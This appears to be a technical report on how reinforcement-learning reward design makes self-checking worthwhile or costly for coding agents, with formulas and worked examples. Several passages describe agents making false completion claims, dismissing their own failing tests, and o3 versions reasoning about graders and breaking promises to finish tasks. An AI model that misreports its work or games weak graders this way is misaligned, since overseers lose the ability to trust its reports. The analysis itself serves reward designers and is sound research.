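# How reward design decides whether it pays a reinforcement-learning agent to check its own work

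## Why a reward can make checking worthwhile or costly

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more common. AI companies use this method to train agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor and a command line. An agent can check its work before declaring it done, for example by writing and running a test. Whether training strengthens or weakens that habit depends on which results the grader rewards.

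*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to make Django, a Python framework for building websites, raise an error when an argument called `real_apps` has the wrong type. The agent's first patch checked the type only if the argument was non-empty, so an empty list raised no error. A second agent's test caught the fault. The first agent then changed one condition, and the new patch passed.

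Just after the first patch, the agent doesn't know about the hole. It can submit the patch as it stands, test it first, or stop and say that the work is unfinished. It has no access to the official tests, which will decide whether the patch counts as correct. Tao and colleagues point out that an ordinary setup doesn't require the agent to run any tests of its own, so a patch can reach the official tests with no evidence that it works.

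### How a score becomes a habit

In this report, the policy is the model's way of choosing what to write next. Given the task and the record so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including commands. A rollout is one complete attempt, from reading the issue to submitting. The grader is the program, test suite or model that scores the agent's result, and the reward is that score.

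Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) writes this as maximising J = E[Σ r_t], where r_t is the reward for the t-th piece of text. If the grader scores only the finished result, every r_t before the last is zero, and J is the expected final score. Reading a file or running a test then brings no reward by itself, so it benefits the agent only if it raises the expected final score.

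In *CodeMidas*, for example, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on 5,545 programming tasks taken from open-source code, with up to 500 turns for each attempt. The test program stayed outside the agent's workspace until the attempt was over. The only reward was the test result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turned those ones and zeros into changes in the model. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times (32 in the Xiaomi run) and compares the reward for each attempt, or rollout, with the group's average. In the original version, a rollout with reward R gets the advantage (R − μ)/σ, where μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.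 Every piece of text in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a pointless test in a successful rollout gets the same boost as the line that fixed the bug.

Suppose that in a group of 32 rollouts on the Django bug, 16 test before submitting and 12 of those pass the grader. The other 16 submit straight away, and 8 pass. The group's mean reward is 20/32, or 0.625. Without the division by σ, which Ye and colleagues also left out, each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.375 and each failing one −0.625. The rollouts that tested average +0.125 and the others average −0.125, so testing becomes more likely. The difference between these averages, 0.25, equals the difference between the two pass rates, 0.75 and 0.5.

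That gap is an estimate of what this reference calls the value of a check, or V: the expected reward with the check minus the expected reward without it. When V is positive, training favours checking. When it is negative, training favours skipping the check. One group gives only a noisy estimate, since the 16 attempts that tested may have had better patches to begin with. Over many groups this sort of luck averages out, and the difference that the test itself makes is left. (Dividing by σ changes the size of the push within a group and can't change its direction.)

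GRPO can only learn from attempts that differ, though. If all the attempts in a group pass, or all fail, a pass-or-fail reward gives each an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight on a collection of about 215,000 maths problems. Similarly, if the model never tests its work, no group contains a tested rollout to reinforce, however large V might be.

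In the Xiaomi run, Ye and colleagues counted the distinct checking commands that the agent ran after its last edit. The average rose from 2.03 per rollout early in training to 2.53 late in training, although the reward had no term for testing. The team also found that on separate practice tasks, attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task by the same version of the model. This difference is not a reliable estimate of V, because an attempt that is going well may also be more likely to have time left for a test. Still, both results are what one would expect if V was positive.

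### The agent need not calculate anything

V describes the pressure that training exerts on the policy. The argument doesn't require the agent to calculate V before deciding whether to check. Similarly, thick fur can spread through a population of foxes because it helps them survive, without any fox reasoning about it.

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it pursue reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. The button strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do that, and those were probably about rubbish. The robot doesn't need the concept of reward, and even if it learns what the button does, it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button. Likewise, an agent trained with a positive V may have learned only to run tests after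 editing code.

Some models reason about their grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through a training run that included no safety training. On tasks designed to bring out such reasoning, two of these versions wrote explicitly about their grader in 30–32% of cases. The researchers also changed the models' beliefs about the grader by training them further on invented documents. After training on documents in which graders reward finishing the task, a late version broke an explicit promise in order to finish it 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the documents described graders that reward honesty.

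Turner's argument shows that an agent needn't aim at reward, and these results show that some agents partly do. This difference matters more after training than when choosing a reward, because training pushes both kinds of agent toward V. An agent that tests out of habit will probably keep testing in its next task, whereas an agent that tests because it expects a grader to reward the result may stop when it believes that there is no grader or that the grader rewards something else.

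### What a check can change

A real check takes some effort. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt instructing an agent to audit a patch it has just submitted. The agent has to work out the correct result from the issue before looking again at what the patch produces. It then writes a throwaway script to compare the two, runs the project's existing tests for every file it touched, and looks for edge cases. According to the prompt, passing the visible tests is "necessary but far from sufficient".

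None of this alters the patch. A check produces information, and the information has value only if the agent does something different because of it. There are three things it might do:

- It can repair the fault, as the agent in the Django case did.
- It can hand over the patch with an honest report that empty lists still get through.
- It can abstain, which means submitting no solution at all.

If the test finds nothing, the agent submits the same patch it would have submitted without testing, and under most reward designs it gets the same reward. A test can also find nothing because it is a bad test. An agent that forgot about empty lists when writing the patch will quite likely forget them again when writing the test. Tao and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which the patch and the test agree but rest on the same incomplete reading of the issue.

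Fixing a real mistake raises the agent's reward only if the grader scores the repaired work higher. If the official tests for the Django bug never include an empty list, the broken patch and the repaired one both pass, and the agent gains nothing from having tested its work. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how one such grader is built from a real code change, including a check that the tests fail on the code before the fix and pass on the code after it. This catches a lot of broken graders, but it can't show that the tests cover everything the issue asked for. If a grader passes wrong work, training strengthens whatever produced it, and if the grader fails correct work, training weakens good behaviour, possibly including careful checking.

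Reward can give an agent even less reason to report a fault honestly than to check for one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything an agent said and did, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. A booking agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. If a grader scores only the outcome, the announcement doesn't affect the reward, whether it is true or false. An agent that finds a fault it can't fix therefore gains no reward by mentioning it.

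### What a check costs

The most obvious drawback of checking is the extra effort. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Without being asked to write tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for only 12 of the issues. When asked to write them, it used 19.8% more output tokens (the units of text a model produces) per issue but solved the same number of issues, 359.

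But effort lowers V only if it lowers the reward. If the grader scores only the final patch, using more tokens doesn't itself reduce the reward, however much they cost to generate. Designers can deliberately penalize length. When Tao and colleagues trained the agent that wrote their tests, they halved the positive reward of any rollout that ran more than eight turns longer than the shortest. A hard limit on turns or tokens can also penalize checking. It has no effect on a check that leaves the agent enough room to finish, but if the check uses up the turns or tokens the agent needed, the agent loses the whole reward.

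Checking can also do damage. A mistaken test can fail a correct patch, and the agent may then change code that had nothing wrong with it. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Chen and colleagues ran each issue once under each prompt, so some of this is surely chance. *ExecCritic* has a cleaner comparison, also on SWE-bench Verified. The same repairing agent solved 61.2% of the issues with no generated tests, 57.3% with tests written by a model of the same kind without special training, and 65.3% with tests from a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol. The quality of the tests was therefore enough to determine whether checking helped or hurt, even before any penalty for the extra steps.

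### Five ways to set the reward

The quality of a test is partly a matter of the agent's skill. The reward is the part that a designer chooses outright, and five designs cover most of the choices:

- A pass-or-fail reward gives 1 for work that the grader passes and 0 for anything else. A wrong patch, an abandoned one and an honestly reported failure all earn the same.
- Hidden tests grade the work with cases that the agent can't see or run. The agent can't get the point just by satisfying the tests in front of it.
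- Partial credit pays for part of the job, say 0.7 for a patch that passes seven tests out of ten.
- Credit for abstaining, or for reporting unfinished work, pays something less than 1 to an agent that admits it has not solved the task.
- A penalty for false completion claims takes reward away when the agent declares the work done and the grader finds that it isn't.

Designers can combine these, as the Xiaomi run did by using a pass-or-fail reward with hidden tests. Anyone choosing among them needs to know the sign of V, which shows whether an agent that tests its patch before submitting gets more or less reward on average than one that doesn't. The sign depends on how likely the patch is to be wrong, how good the test is, and how much reward each ending gives, all of which can go into one formula. Even under a single reward design, the same test can raise the average reward for a shaky patch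 and lower it for one that is almost certainly right.

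## Calculating what a check is worth to the agent

Suppose an agent has just finished a patch and can either submit it now or test it first. Working out V for that test takes four facts about the agent and its check:

- p, the probability that the work is correct before any check
- d, the probability that the check finds the fault when the work is wrong
- s, the probability that the agent repairs a fault once it has found it
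- c, the cost of the check, in units where correct work claimed as complete earns 1

It also takes three facts about the reward. The grader passes wrong work with probability q. An agent that abstains, or reports its work as unfinished, earns a. An agent that claims to have finished pays a penalty of L if the grader finds that the claim is false. Claiming completion of wrong work therefore earns 1 with probability q and −L otherwise, which averages out at

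w = q − (1 − q)L.

If a pass-or-fail grader catches every fault, then q, a, L and w are all zero. Other reward designs affect checking by changing w, a or L.

### From the possible outcomes to a formula

An agent that submits without checking earns 1 if the work is correct and w on average if it is wrong. Its expected reward is p + (1 − p)w. Assume that this is more than a, so that an agent that doesn't check would rather claim completion than abstain. (If a is higher than that, the unchecked agent abstains, and the comparison has to start from a instead.)

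Now suppose the agent checks its work and the check never raises a false alarm. The check changes the reward only when it finds a fault, which happens with probability (1 − p)d.

If the agent repairs the fault, its reward rises from w to 1, a gain of 1 − w. If it can't, it has to choose between claiming completion anyway, which earns w, and admitting the failure, which earns a. An agent that picks whichever pays more gains a − w if that is positive, and otherwise gains nothing. Weighting these gains by their probabilities and subtracting the cost gives

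V = (1 − p)d[s(1 − w) + (1 − s)max(0, a − w)] − c.

This is the value of a check to a free reporter, meaning an agent that claims whatever pays best, whatever its check has shown. A bound reporter admits a failure once it has found one, even where a false claim would pay more. It always gets a for a fault it can't repair, so its formula has a − w in place of max(0, a − w):

V = (1 − p)d[s(1 − w) + (1 − s)(a − w)] − c.

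The only difference is that a − w can be negative.

Both formulas assume that the grader always passes correct work and that the agent knows when a repair has failed. An agent that wrongly believes its repair worked will say the work is complete and earn w, whichever kind of reporter it is.

### A worked example

Let p = 0.4, d = 0.6, s = 0.5 and c = 0.05. Out of 100 attempts, 40 are correct and 60 are wrong. Checking finds the fault in 36 of the 60. The agent repairs 18 of these, which leaves 18 detected faults unrepaired and 24 faults undetected. The checks deduct 5 points in total.

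| Grader and agent | Points without checking | Points with checking, after the cost | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pass-or-fail grader | 40 | 53 | +0.13 |
| The same grader, but repair is impossible (s = 0) | 40 | 35 | −0.05 |
| Grader passes 70% of wrong work (q = 0.7, a = L = 0), free reporter | 82 | 82.4 | +0.004 |
| The same grader, bound reporter | 82 | 69.8 | −0.122 |

With a sound grader, the 18 repairs earn 18 points, and checking deducts 5. If the agent can't repair anything, it still finds 36 faults, but finding them earns nothing because an admitted failure and a failed submission both score zero.

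A grader that passes 70% of wrong work makes repairs much less valuable. A broken patch already earns 0.7 on average, so fixing it adds only 0.3. The 18 repairs are now worth 5.4 points, barely more than the agent loses by running the checks.

A free reporter never loses more than c by checking, because neither term inside the square brackets can be negative. In the worst case, the check doesn't change what the agent does. This is a case of a more general result that I. J. Good proved in 1967. As Torsell (2024) puts it in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it.

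A bound reporter can't ignore the evidence from a check. In the example, it admits 18 failures that it would otherwise have submitted for 0.7 points each, so it scores 12.6 points less than the free reporter. If it hadn't checked, it would have claimed that the same broken patches were complete, but it wouldn't have been dishonest because it wouldn't have known they were broken. An honest agent therefore scores higher under this grader if it doesn't check.

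Training could remove that loss in two ways. The agent might stop checking, which would raise its score from 69.8 to 82, or it might keep checking but start making false claims, which would raise it to 82.4. So if an agent still runs its tests late in training, a designer can't conclude that it still reports their results accurately.

Some graders are worse than one with q = 0.7. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review finished code by coding agents, half of it correct and half wrong. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but they rejected 41–58% of the correct code. For every model, the acceptance rate for correct code was at most 15 percentage points higher than for wrong code.

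If one of these reviewers were the grader, with a and L at zero, a repair would therefore raise the agent's expected reward by at most 0.15. The example's 18 repairs would add at most 2.7 points, and V would be −0.023 or lower even for a free reporter. The agent that wrote the wrong code in this experiment had already failed to catch its faults, so they were probably harder to spot than average. Even so, a model reviewer could easily be too weak a grader to make checking worthwhile for the agent.

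### Which kind of reporter is a real agent?

Real agents probably fall somewhere between the free and the bound reporter. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, gave ten coding agents a series of requests, each extending a software feature that the agent had built earlier. In 367 cases the agent finished a request with its last test failing. In 321 of these (87.5%), it stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or already existed. It had tested that explanation in only 23 of the 321 cases, by running the same test on the code it started from.

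Some of these explanations were surely right, since 45.2% of the requests that ended on a failing test passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. But an agent can collect a free reporter's reward without deliberately lying, just by finding a reason to disregard its own test. If the grader passes a lot of wrong work, training will reinforce that habit, because w is higher than a.

Cuadron and Gupta found something similar when they sampled 300 wrong submissions. In at least 43 of them, a test that failed in grading had also appeared in the agent's own test output and was still failing the last time it appeared there.

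### Checks that break correct work

So far a check on correct work has been harmless, but a false alarm can lead the agent to break it. Let b be the probability that checking correct work leads to this. Each such case lowers the reward from 1 to w, so the formula needs another term:

V = (1 − p)d[s(1 − w) + (1 − s)max(0, a − w)] − pb(1 − w) − c.

A free reporter can now lose more than c. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes an agent that weighs evidence correctly, and such an agent wouldn't act on an alarm that was likely to be false. A bound reporter that believes a false alarm and can't find anything to fix may also report correct work as unfinished and lose 1 − a.

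With a sound grader and no credit for admitting failure, the formula reduces to V = (1 − p)ds − pb − c. Without the cost term c, this is an identity that *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses to study any extra step in which a model revises an answer. The change in accuracy equals the share of answers the step corrects minus the share it spoils. To improve accuracy, the step must correct wrong answers at more than p/(1 − p) times the rate at which it spoils right ones. That multiple is 3 when 75% of answers are initially right, and 19 when 95% are.

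Reitich applies this to a published result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems without outside feedback, and its score fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the review could have corrected nine at most, and it must have spoiled at least eight correct ones. A review that corrected wrong answers and spoiled correct ones at the same rates might well have helped a weaker model.

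The balance between errors corrected and errors introduced also differs between models on the same task. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when an error in a simulation matters to the recommendation drawn from it. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its choices, it corrected 31 errors and introduced 10, a net improvement of 21. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net improvement of 2.

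For coding agents, b may be quite small. Cuadron and Gupta randomly told two models that correct submissions had failed verification. The models nearly always changed the code in response, but one broke it only 1.4% of the time and the other 1.7%. When the message arrived in a fresh conversation, where the agent had no memory of writing the code, the rate rose to 3.5–11.4%, depending on the model and how often the false alarms came.

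These figures are for cases where an alarm has already gone off, so b, the chance of a false alarm times the chance that the agent responds by breaking something, is lower. On the other hand, the agent in this experiment learned only that verification had failed. A bad test that the agent wrote itself points to a particular line or behaviour, and may do more harm by leading the agent to change the part that was right.

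The two models also made a median of about six to eight further calls after each false alarm, which add to c if the reward penalizes length.

### Measuring the inputs

To estimate V, a designer has to know how good the agent's work was before the check. The designer can't tell this from the final result, because the agent may have fixed or broken something by then.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* by comparing each attempt with an earlier point in the same attempt. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1, in which an agent works through a command line. Three language models then read the record of every attempt and marked where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment, then ran the official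 tests to get the score the agent would have received if it had stopped there.

The replay produced a usable score in 2,498 of 2,549 cases. The labels are less certain than the scores. On 20 hand-checked records, the three labelling models were right 77–87% of the time, although the study mostly used their majority answer.

Averaged over the ten models, the results were:

- Agents began a check after 99.53% of complete solutions.
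- The checks detected 61.43% of wrong solutions.
- Agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected.
- When a check signalled an error, the solution really was wrong 92.65% of the time.
- When a check found no error, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time.

Despite the last figure, a passing check was useful. Only 31.93% of first solutions were correct, and a pass raised the probability of correct work to about 52%.

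The detection and repair rates are estimates of d and s. Their product is 0.303, so under a sound pass-or-fail reward, ignoring false alarms, V is roughly 0.3(1 − p) − c. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if c is below about 0.3(1 − p). At the study's average initial accuracy, this limit is 0.21, about a fifth of the reward for a correct solution. If 90% of solutions were already correct and the other rates stayed the same, it would be 0.03.

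This calculation multiplies averages, and a product of averages generally differs from the average of the products. Luo and colleagues also list the rates for each model, and repeating the calculation with those gives break-even costs from about 0.15 to 0.24, with a mean of 0.185.

The range is narrow because the strong and weak models differed in ways that partly cancelled out. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, got only 12% of its first solutions right. Its checks caught 70% of the wrong ones, but it repaired just 24% of the errors it caught. GPT-5.5 got 49% right at first and detected only half of its errors, but it repaired three quarters of those it detected. Its break-even cost was 0.19, compared with 0.15 for Qwen3.5-9B, so checking was still worth a good deal to the more capable model on these tasks.

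The models gained more accuracy than the formula suggests, an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the attempt. This is most likely because the detection rate covers only the first round of checks, and agents often kept working and testing after that. The initial and final scores also cover slightly different sets of attempts, which may account for some of the gap.

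The repair rate s depends on what the check reveals as well as on the agent. GPT-5.6 repaired 30.0% of its mistakes in one round when Cuadron and Gupta told it only that its work had failed, and 46.4% when they also named the failing tests. So a value of s measured with a detailed check doesn't apply to a check that returns only pass or fail.

The reward lost by checking, c, depends on the length penalty and turn limit in the training setup. If the only danger is running out of turns, a c of 0.05 in the worked example with a sound grader would mean that checking used up the agent's turns in about 9 attempts out of 100. In some designs, the loss depends on whether the agent succeeds. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) multiplies the final reward by a discount for each check, so an agent that fails anyway loses nothing by having checked.

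Estimating q requires a better grader than the one used in training, such as a larger test suite or careful human review of a sample. Otherwise, wrong work that the training grader passes will count as correct, and p will look higher than it is.

### First drafts and finished work

Luo and colleagues may be counting a first draft as a complete solution. In one of their examples, the agent had to finish a formal proof that addition gives the same result in either order, and then compile it. They count the proof as complete when the agent first writes it out in full, and they count the first attempt to compile it as a check. The compiler reported an error, and the agent fixed it. But the task required the compiled file, so the agent would have had to run the compiler even if it wasn't trying to check its work.

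Tasks like this help explain why nearly every attempt included a check. They also mean that the study's values of p and d describe an early stage of the work, when there are many errors and some are easy to find. A designer may instead want to know whether one more test is worthwhile just before the agent submits.

In the worked example, the value of another check falls quickly. With a sound grader, the first check is worth +0.13. If it finds nothing, the probability that the work is correct rises from 0.4 to 0.625, and a second check of the same quality is worth +0.06. After two clean checks the probability is 0.81, and a third check is worth +0.01. A fourth would be worth −0.02, so the agent should submit instead.

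Even this overstates the value of later checks, because it assumes that each one has an independent 60% chance of finding the fault. Tests by the same agent tend to repeat its misreadings. Wang and colleagues examined 239 cases in which an agent's tests covered every stated requirement and passed, but the hidden tests for the new behaviour failed. None of these cases involved a fault inherited from the previous request. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of the failures.

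By the time an agent submits, its own tests may catch very few of the remaining errors. Cuadron and Gupta compared their 300 wrong submissions with 300 correct ones. The agent's last test run had passed in 78% of the wrong submissions and 73% of the correct ones, so a passing final run was no sign that the work was right. The earlier tests may still have been useful, since the agents may already have repaired everything those tests could catch. But a value of d measured on first drafts would greatly overstate how well the same kind of test catches errors just before submission.

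### How the scaffold affects the estimate

All ten models in the terminal study used a scaffold called Terminus-2, a program that gives the model instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. Luo and colleagues point out that the basic Terminus-2 prompt doesn't tell the model to test its work, so the agents themselves chose to test it. But developer notes on SkillsMP suggest that the scaffold has an "are you sure?" step before it accepts a task as complete. The study didn't count that question as a check, but it could have led an agent to run one.

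The habit isn't limited to Terminus-2. Cuadron and Gupta used a different scaffold, mini-swe-agent, for their main runs. In an earlier set of runs, they found that agents had run some kind of test before 99.7% of the sampled wrong submissions and 98.7% of the correct ones. The form of the check varies more. When Chen and colleagues removed the default testing instructions from the mini-swe-agent prompt, Kimi K2 Thinking stopped writing new test files on 68.0% of the 500 issues and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner on 74.6%, although both could still run existing tests or try out a line of code.

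A scaffold can also change how often the agent succeeds. Cuadron and Gupta tried four models in mini-swe-agent and three other scaffolds, and none completed more projects in any of the others than in mini-swe-agent. One model's completion rate was 29 percentage points lower in one of the other scaffolds. The safest course is to measure p, d and s in the scaffold that will be used for training.

Near-universal checking also changes which decision V should describe. If 99.5% of attempts include a check, only about one in seven GRPO groups of 32 will contain any attempt without one, so training has little chance to affect whether the agent checks at all. It can still affect how many tests the agent runs, how demanding they are, and what the agent does when one fails. For such an agent, d should be the chance that a further or better test finds a fault the usual ones miss, and c should be only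 the extra cost of that test.

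## Using a plain pass-or-fail reward

The simplest reward gives 1 for work that passes and 0 for everything else. If the grader catches every fault, a wrong patch, an abandoned one and an honest report of failure all earn nothing. Then w and a are both zero, and the formula shrinks to

V = (1 − p)ds − c.

Checking therefore pays only through repair, for free and bound reporters alike.

In the worked example, V was +0.13 for an agent that got 40% of its work right at first (p = 0.40). With the same check, V falls to zero at p = 0.83 and to −0.035 at p = 0.95. So a reward that encourages checking early in training can discourage it later, just because the agent has improved. That may be fine if c reflects the resources the check uses. If c comes from a tight turn limit, the designer can loosen the limit.

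### Faults the agent can't repair

Some tasks are infeasible, for example because they need a library that the agent can't install. For these tasks, s is zero and V is −c, however good the check is.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent deciding whether to verify a remembered fact before acting on it. If the agent would refuse to act whatever it found, verifying is "strictly wasteful". With a pass-or-fail reward, an agent that finds a failure might act differently by reporting it, but it would still earn zero.

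If the reward doesn't penalize checking, infeasible tasks do no harm in GRPO, because every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing. But if the designer subtracts a small penalty for length, that penalty becomes the only difference between the attempts' scores, so the model learns to fail quickly. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead has the model being trained rank its own failed attempts by how it behaved in them, which gives it something useful to learn from when every attempt fails.

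Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, makes the problem much worse. Suppose half the attempts at an infeasible task include a check, which carries a penalty of 0.05. The scores are −0.05 and 0, and their standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are −1 for attempts with a check and +1 for those without. These are as large as the advantages when half the attempts at a task succeed and half fail.

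Suppose the agent has one checking habit for all tasks, and feasible tasks have a V of +0.13, as in the worked example. Training would then discourage checking overall once infeasible tasks made up more than about 72% of the training set without the division, or about 12% with it.

One remedy is to multiply the reward by a discount for each check instead of subtracting a penalty, so that the agent no longer learns from infeasible tasks to skip the check.

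Another option is to remove the infeasible tasks. According to *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), practitioners routinely discard tasks that models always solve or never solve. Ye and colleagues did this for the Xiaomi run by having a frontier model attempt each task several times and keeping only the tasks it sometimes passed and sometimes failed. They point out that when every attempt fails, the task may be too hard or its tests may be faulty, and the scores don't show which.

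Filtering protects the checking habit, but the agent then never practises recognizing an infeasible task. If it will meet such tasks in use, the reward has to treat an admitted failure differently from a wrong submission. A plain pass-or-fail reward scores them the same, so guessing has a higher expected reward than admitting failure whenever the guess has any chance of passing.

### Where the plain reward is good enough

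The plain reward is a sensible choice when the agent can usually fix the problems it finds and checking takes little effort. The Xiaomi run met both conditions fairly well, and the increase in checking carried over to tasks outside the training set. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the average number of distinct checking commands after the last edit rose from 2.01 to 2.61. On ProgramBench, where the agent rebuilds whole programs, it rose only from 0.93 to 0.99.

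When Chen and colleagues told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write new test files, it used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 304 of the 500 issues, down from 317. Taken at face value, this means writing tests raised the solve rate by 2.6 percentage points, so a length penalty of more than 0.026 for the extra tokens would have made V negative. The true benefit could easily be zero, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in solve rate runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2.

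Chen and colleagues also found that agents ran their new tests an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on issues they solved. A penalty subtracted for running tests would therefore fall more heavily on failed attempts, which already receive no reward.

Time limits can also discourage checking. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on two sources of tasks. With one source, tool calls per attempt rose by 31% and phrases in which the model corrected itself rose by 81%. With the other, tool calls fell by 8% and self-corrections fell by 59%.

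These figures measure checking only imperfectly. The model started with 0.63 self-corrections per attempt in one comparison and 19.7 in the other, so they probably used different kinds of test task. The second source is also called "llm-verifier-freelancer", which suggests that a language model graded it. Still, the same training recipe can clearly make an agent either more or less thorough.

The more thorough agent eventually ran into the time limit. Attempts that took more than 30 minutes scored zero, and late in training about 80% of attempts timed out. The average reward fell from a peak near 0.51 to about 0.13. Raoof and colleagues used a version of the model from before the collapse. A designer who sees checking increase during training should therefore also watch the timeout rate.

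An agent can also check its work more often without checking it better. *FABSVer* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained on outcome rewards lacked robust self-verification. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), such training made models better at judging an answer from the final result alone, but could make them worse at judging it from the full reasoning. The detection rate d can therefore change during training, so a designer should remeasure it rather than rely on the initial value.

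### When to open the box

So far V has been an average over many tasks. An agent that knew p for its current task could do better by checking only when V was positive for that task. Ding and colleagues tested whether a language model can do this, starting with a puzzle that has an exact solution.

One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to hold it. It can commit to a box, which ends the game, or verify one by looking inside. Each verification multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The paper's rule is to commit to the likeliest box if its probability of holding the prize is greater than γ, and otherwise to verify that box.

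To see where the rule comes from, let q be the probability of the best guess. Committing earns q on average. Verifying that box earns

γ[q + (1 − q)v],

where v is the value of playing on with the remaining boxes if this one is empty. With two boxes, an empty one reveals where the prize is, so v is 1 and verifying earns exactly γ. The agent should then commit if q is greater than γ.

With three boxes the rule is approximate, because v can be less than 1. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and γ is 0.65. Under the rule, the agent should verify, since 0.6 is less than 0.65. But if the first box is empty, the other two are equally likely and the rest of the game is worth 0.65, so verifying earns 0.65 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.65), or about 0.56, while committing earns 0.6. The exact policy, which Ding and colleagues used for scoring, compares the two values at every step.

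They gave 100 three-box games to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, without training it on the game. The model followed the optimal policy in 23% of games when the prompt left out the probabilities and in 94% when the prompt included them. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the optimal policy's 0.649. The model needed to reason first. With its thinking mode turned off, it followed the optimal policy in only 20% of games, even when given the probabilities.

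Some of the improvement was inevitable, since a model can't follow a policy that depends on probabilities it hasn't seen. But the 94% shows that a small model can work out whether a check is worthwhile when it is given the relevant numbers, which a coding agent usually has to estimate.

### Unit tests with a price

The second experiment was closer to programming. The agent had to answer a question about a data file without knowing which character separated the columns, which quotation mark the file used, or whether to skip the first row, though the filename gave hints. The agent could run a unit test to learn one of these settings for certain. It could also write code based on a guess and run it. Each test and each code run multiplied the reward for a correct answer by its own discount factor.

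These tests come before the code, so they don't check finished work. The agent still faces the same choice between using resources to get information and going ahead without it.

In one of the paper's examples, a test multiplies the reward by 0.77, and the file has a 59% chance of using double quotation marks. Suppose the quotation style is the only uncertainty and a failed run reveals the mistake. If each run multiplies the reward by 0.35, testing first is slightly better, earning 0.27 compared with 0.26 for guessing. If each run multiplies it by 0.88, guessing is better, earning 0.83 compared with 0.68 for testing first.

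Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 1,400 of these tasks, each at four relative prices. The prompt stated the prices, but at every price the agent ran at least one test before its first piece of code. A second version also received probabilities for the file's settings, which a tiny separate model had learned to estimate from filenames. This version varied its behaviour with the price.

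| Qwen3-8B on the file-reading task | Tests per task | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.67 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Ordinary RL | 2.13 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| RL with estimated probabilities | 1.98 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

The difference between 0.259 and 0.268 is small, and the estimates brought a statistically significant gain only at the two settings where the penalty for running code was lowest relative to the penalty for testing. Where the penalty for running code was high, testing first was usually right anyway, so a fixed habit of doing so worked almost as well.

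The model learned the same habit for every task, even though the sign of V varied between tasks. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the probabilities through RL. Another, simpler reason may be that the untrained model already tested first every time, and GRPO can't reinforce an alternative that the model never tries. Ordinary RL did reduce the number of tests, presumably because that number varied between attempts.

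Supplying estimates also carries the risk that they are wrong. When the researchers replaced them with confidently wrong ones, the average reward dropped to 0.203, well below that of ordinary RL. It was 0.251 with uniform probabilities, which carry no information.

### Paying for each search

Ding and colleagues also tested search. Qwen3-8B could answer a factual question from memory or first retrieve a document, which discounted the reward for a right answer. The best policy is to retrieve when the chance of being right afterwards, multiplied by the discount, is at least the chance of being right from memory. Without training, the model's average reward was 0.283, or 0.293 when the prompt included its estimated chance of being right from memory. The researchers had to correct that estimate first because the model's stated confidence was very inaccurate.

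In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained a model to choose between answering directly and searching for help. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, multiplied by a penalty for unnecessary searches. They prove that the optimal policy answers without searching if and only if its chance of being right is greater than the highest expected reward it could get by searching.

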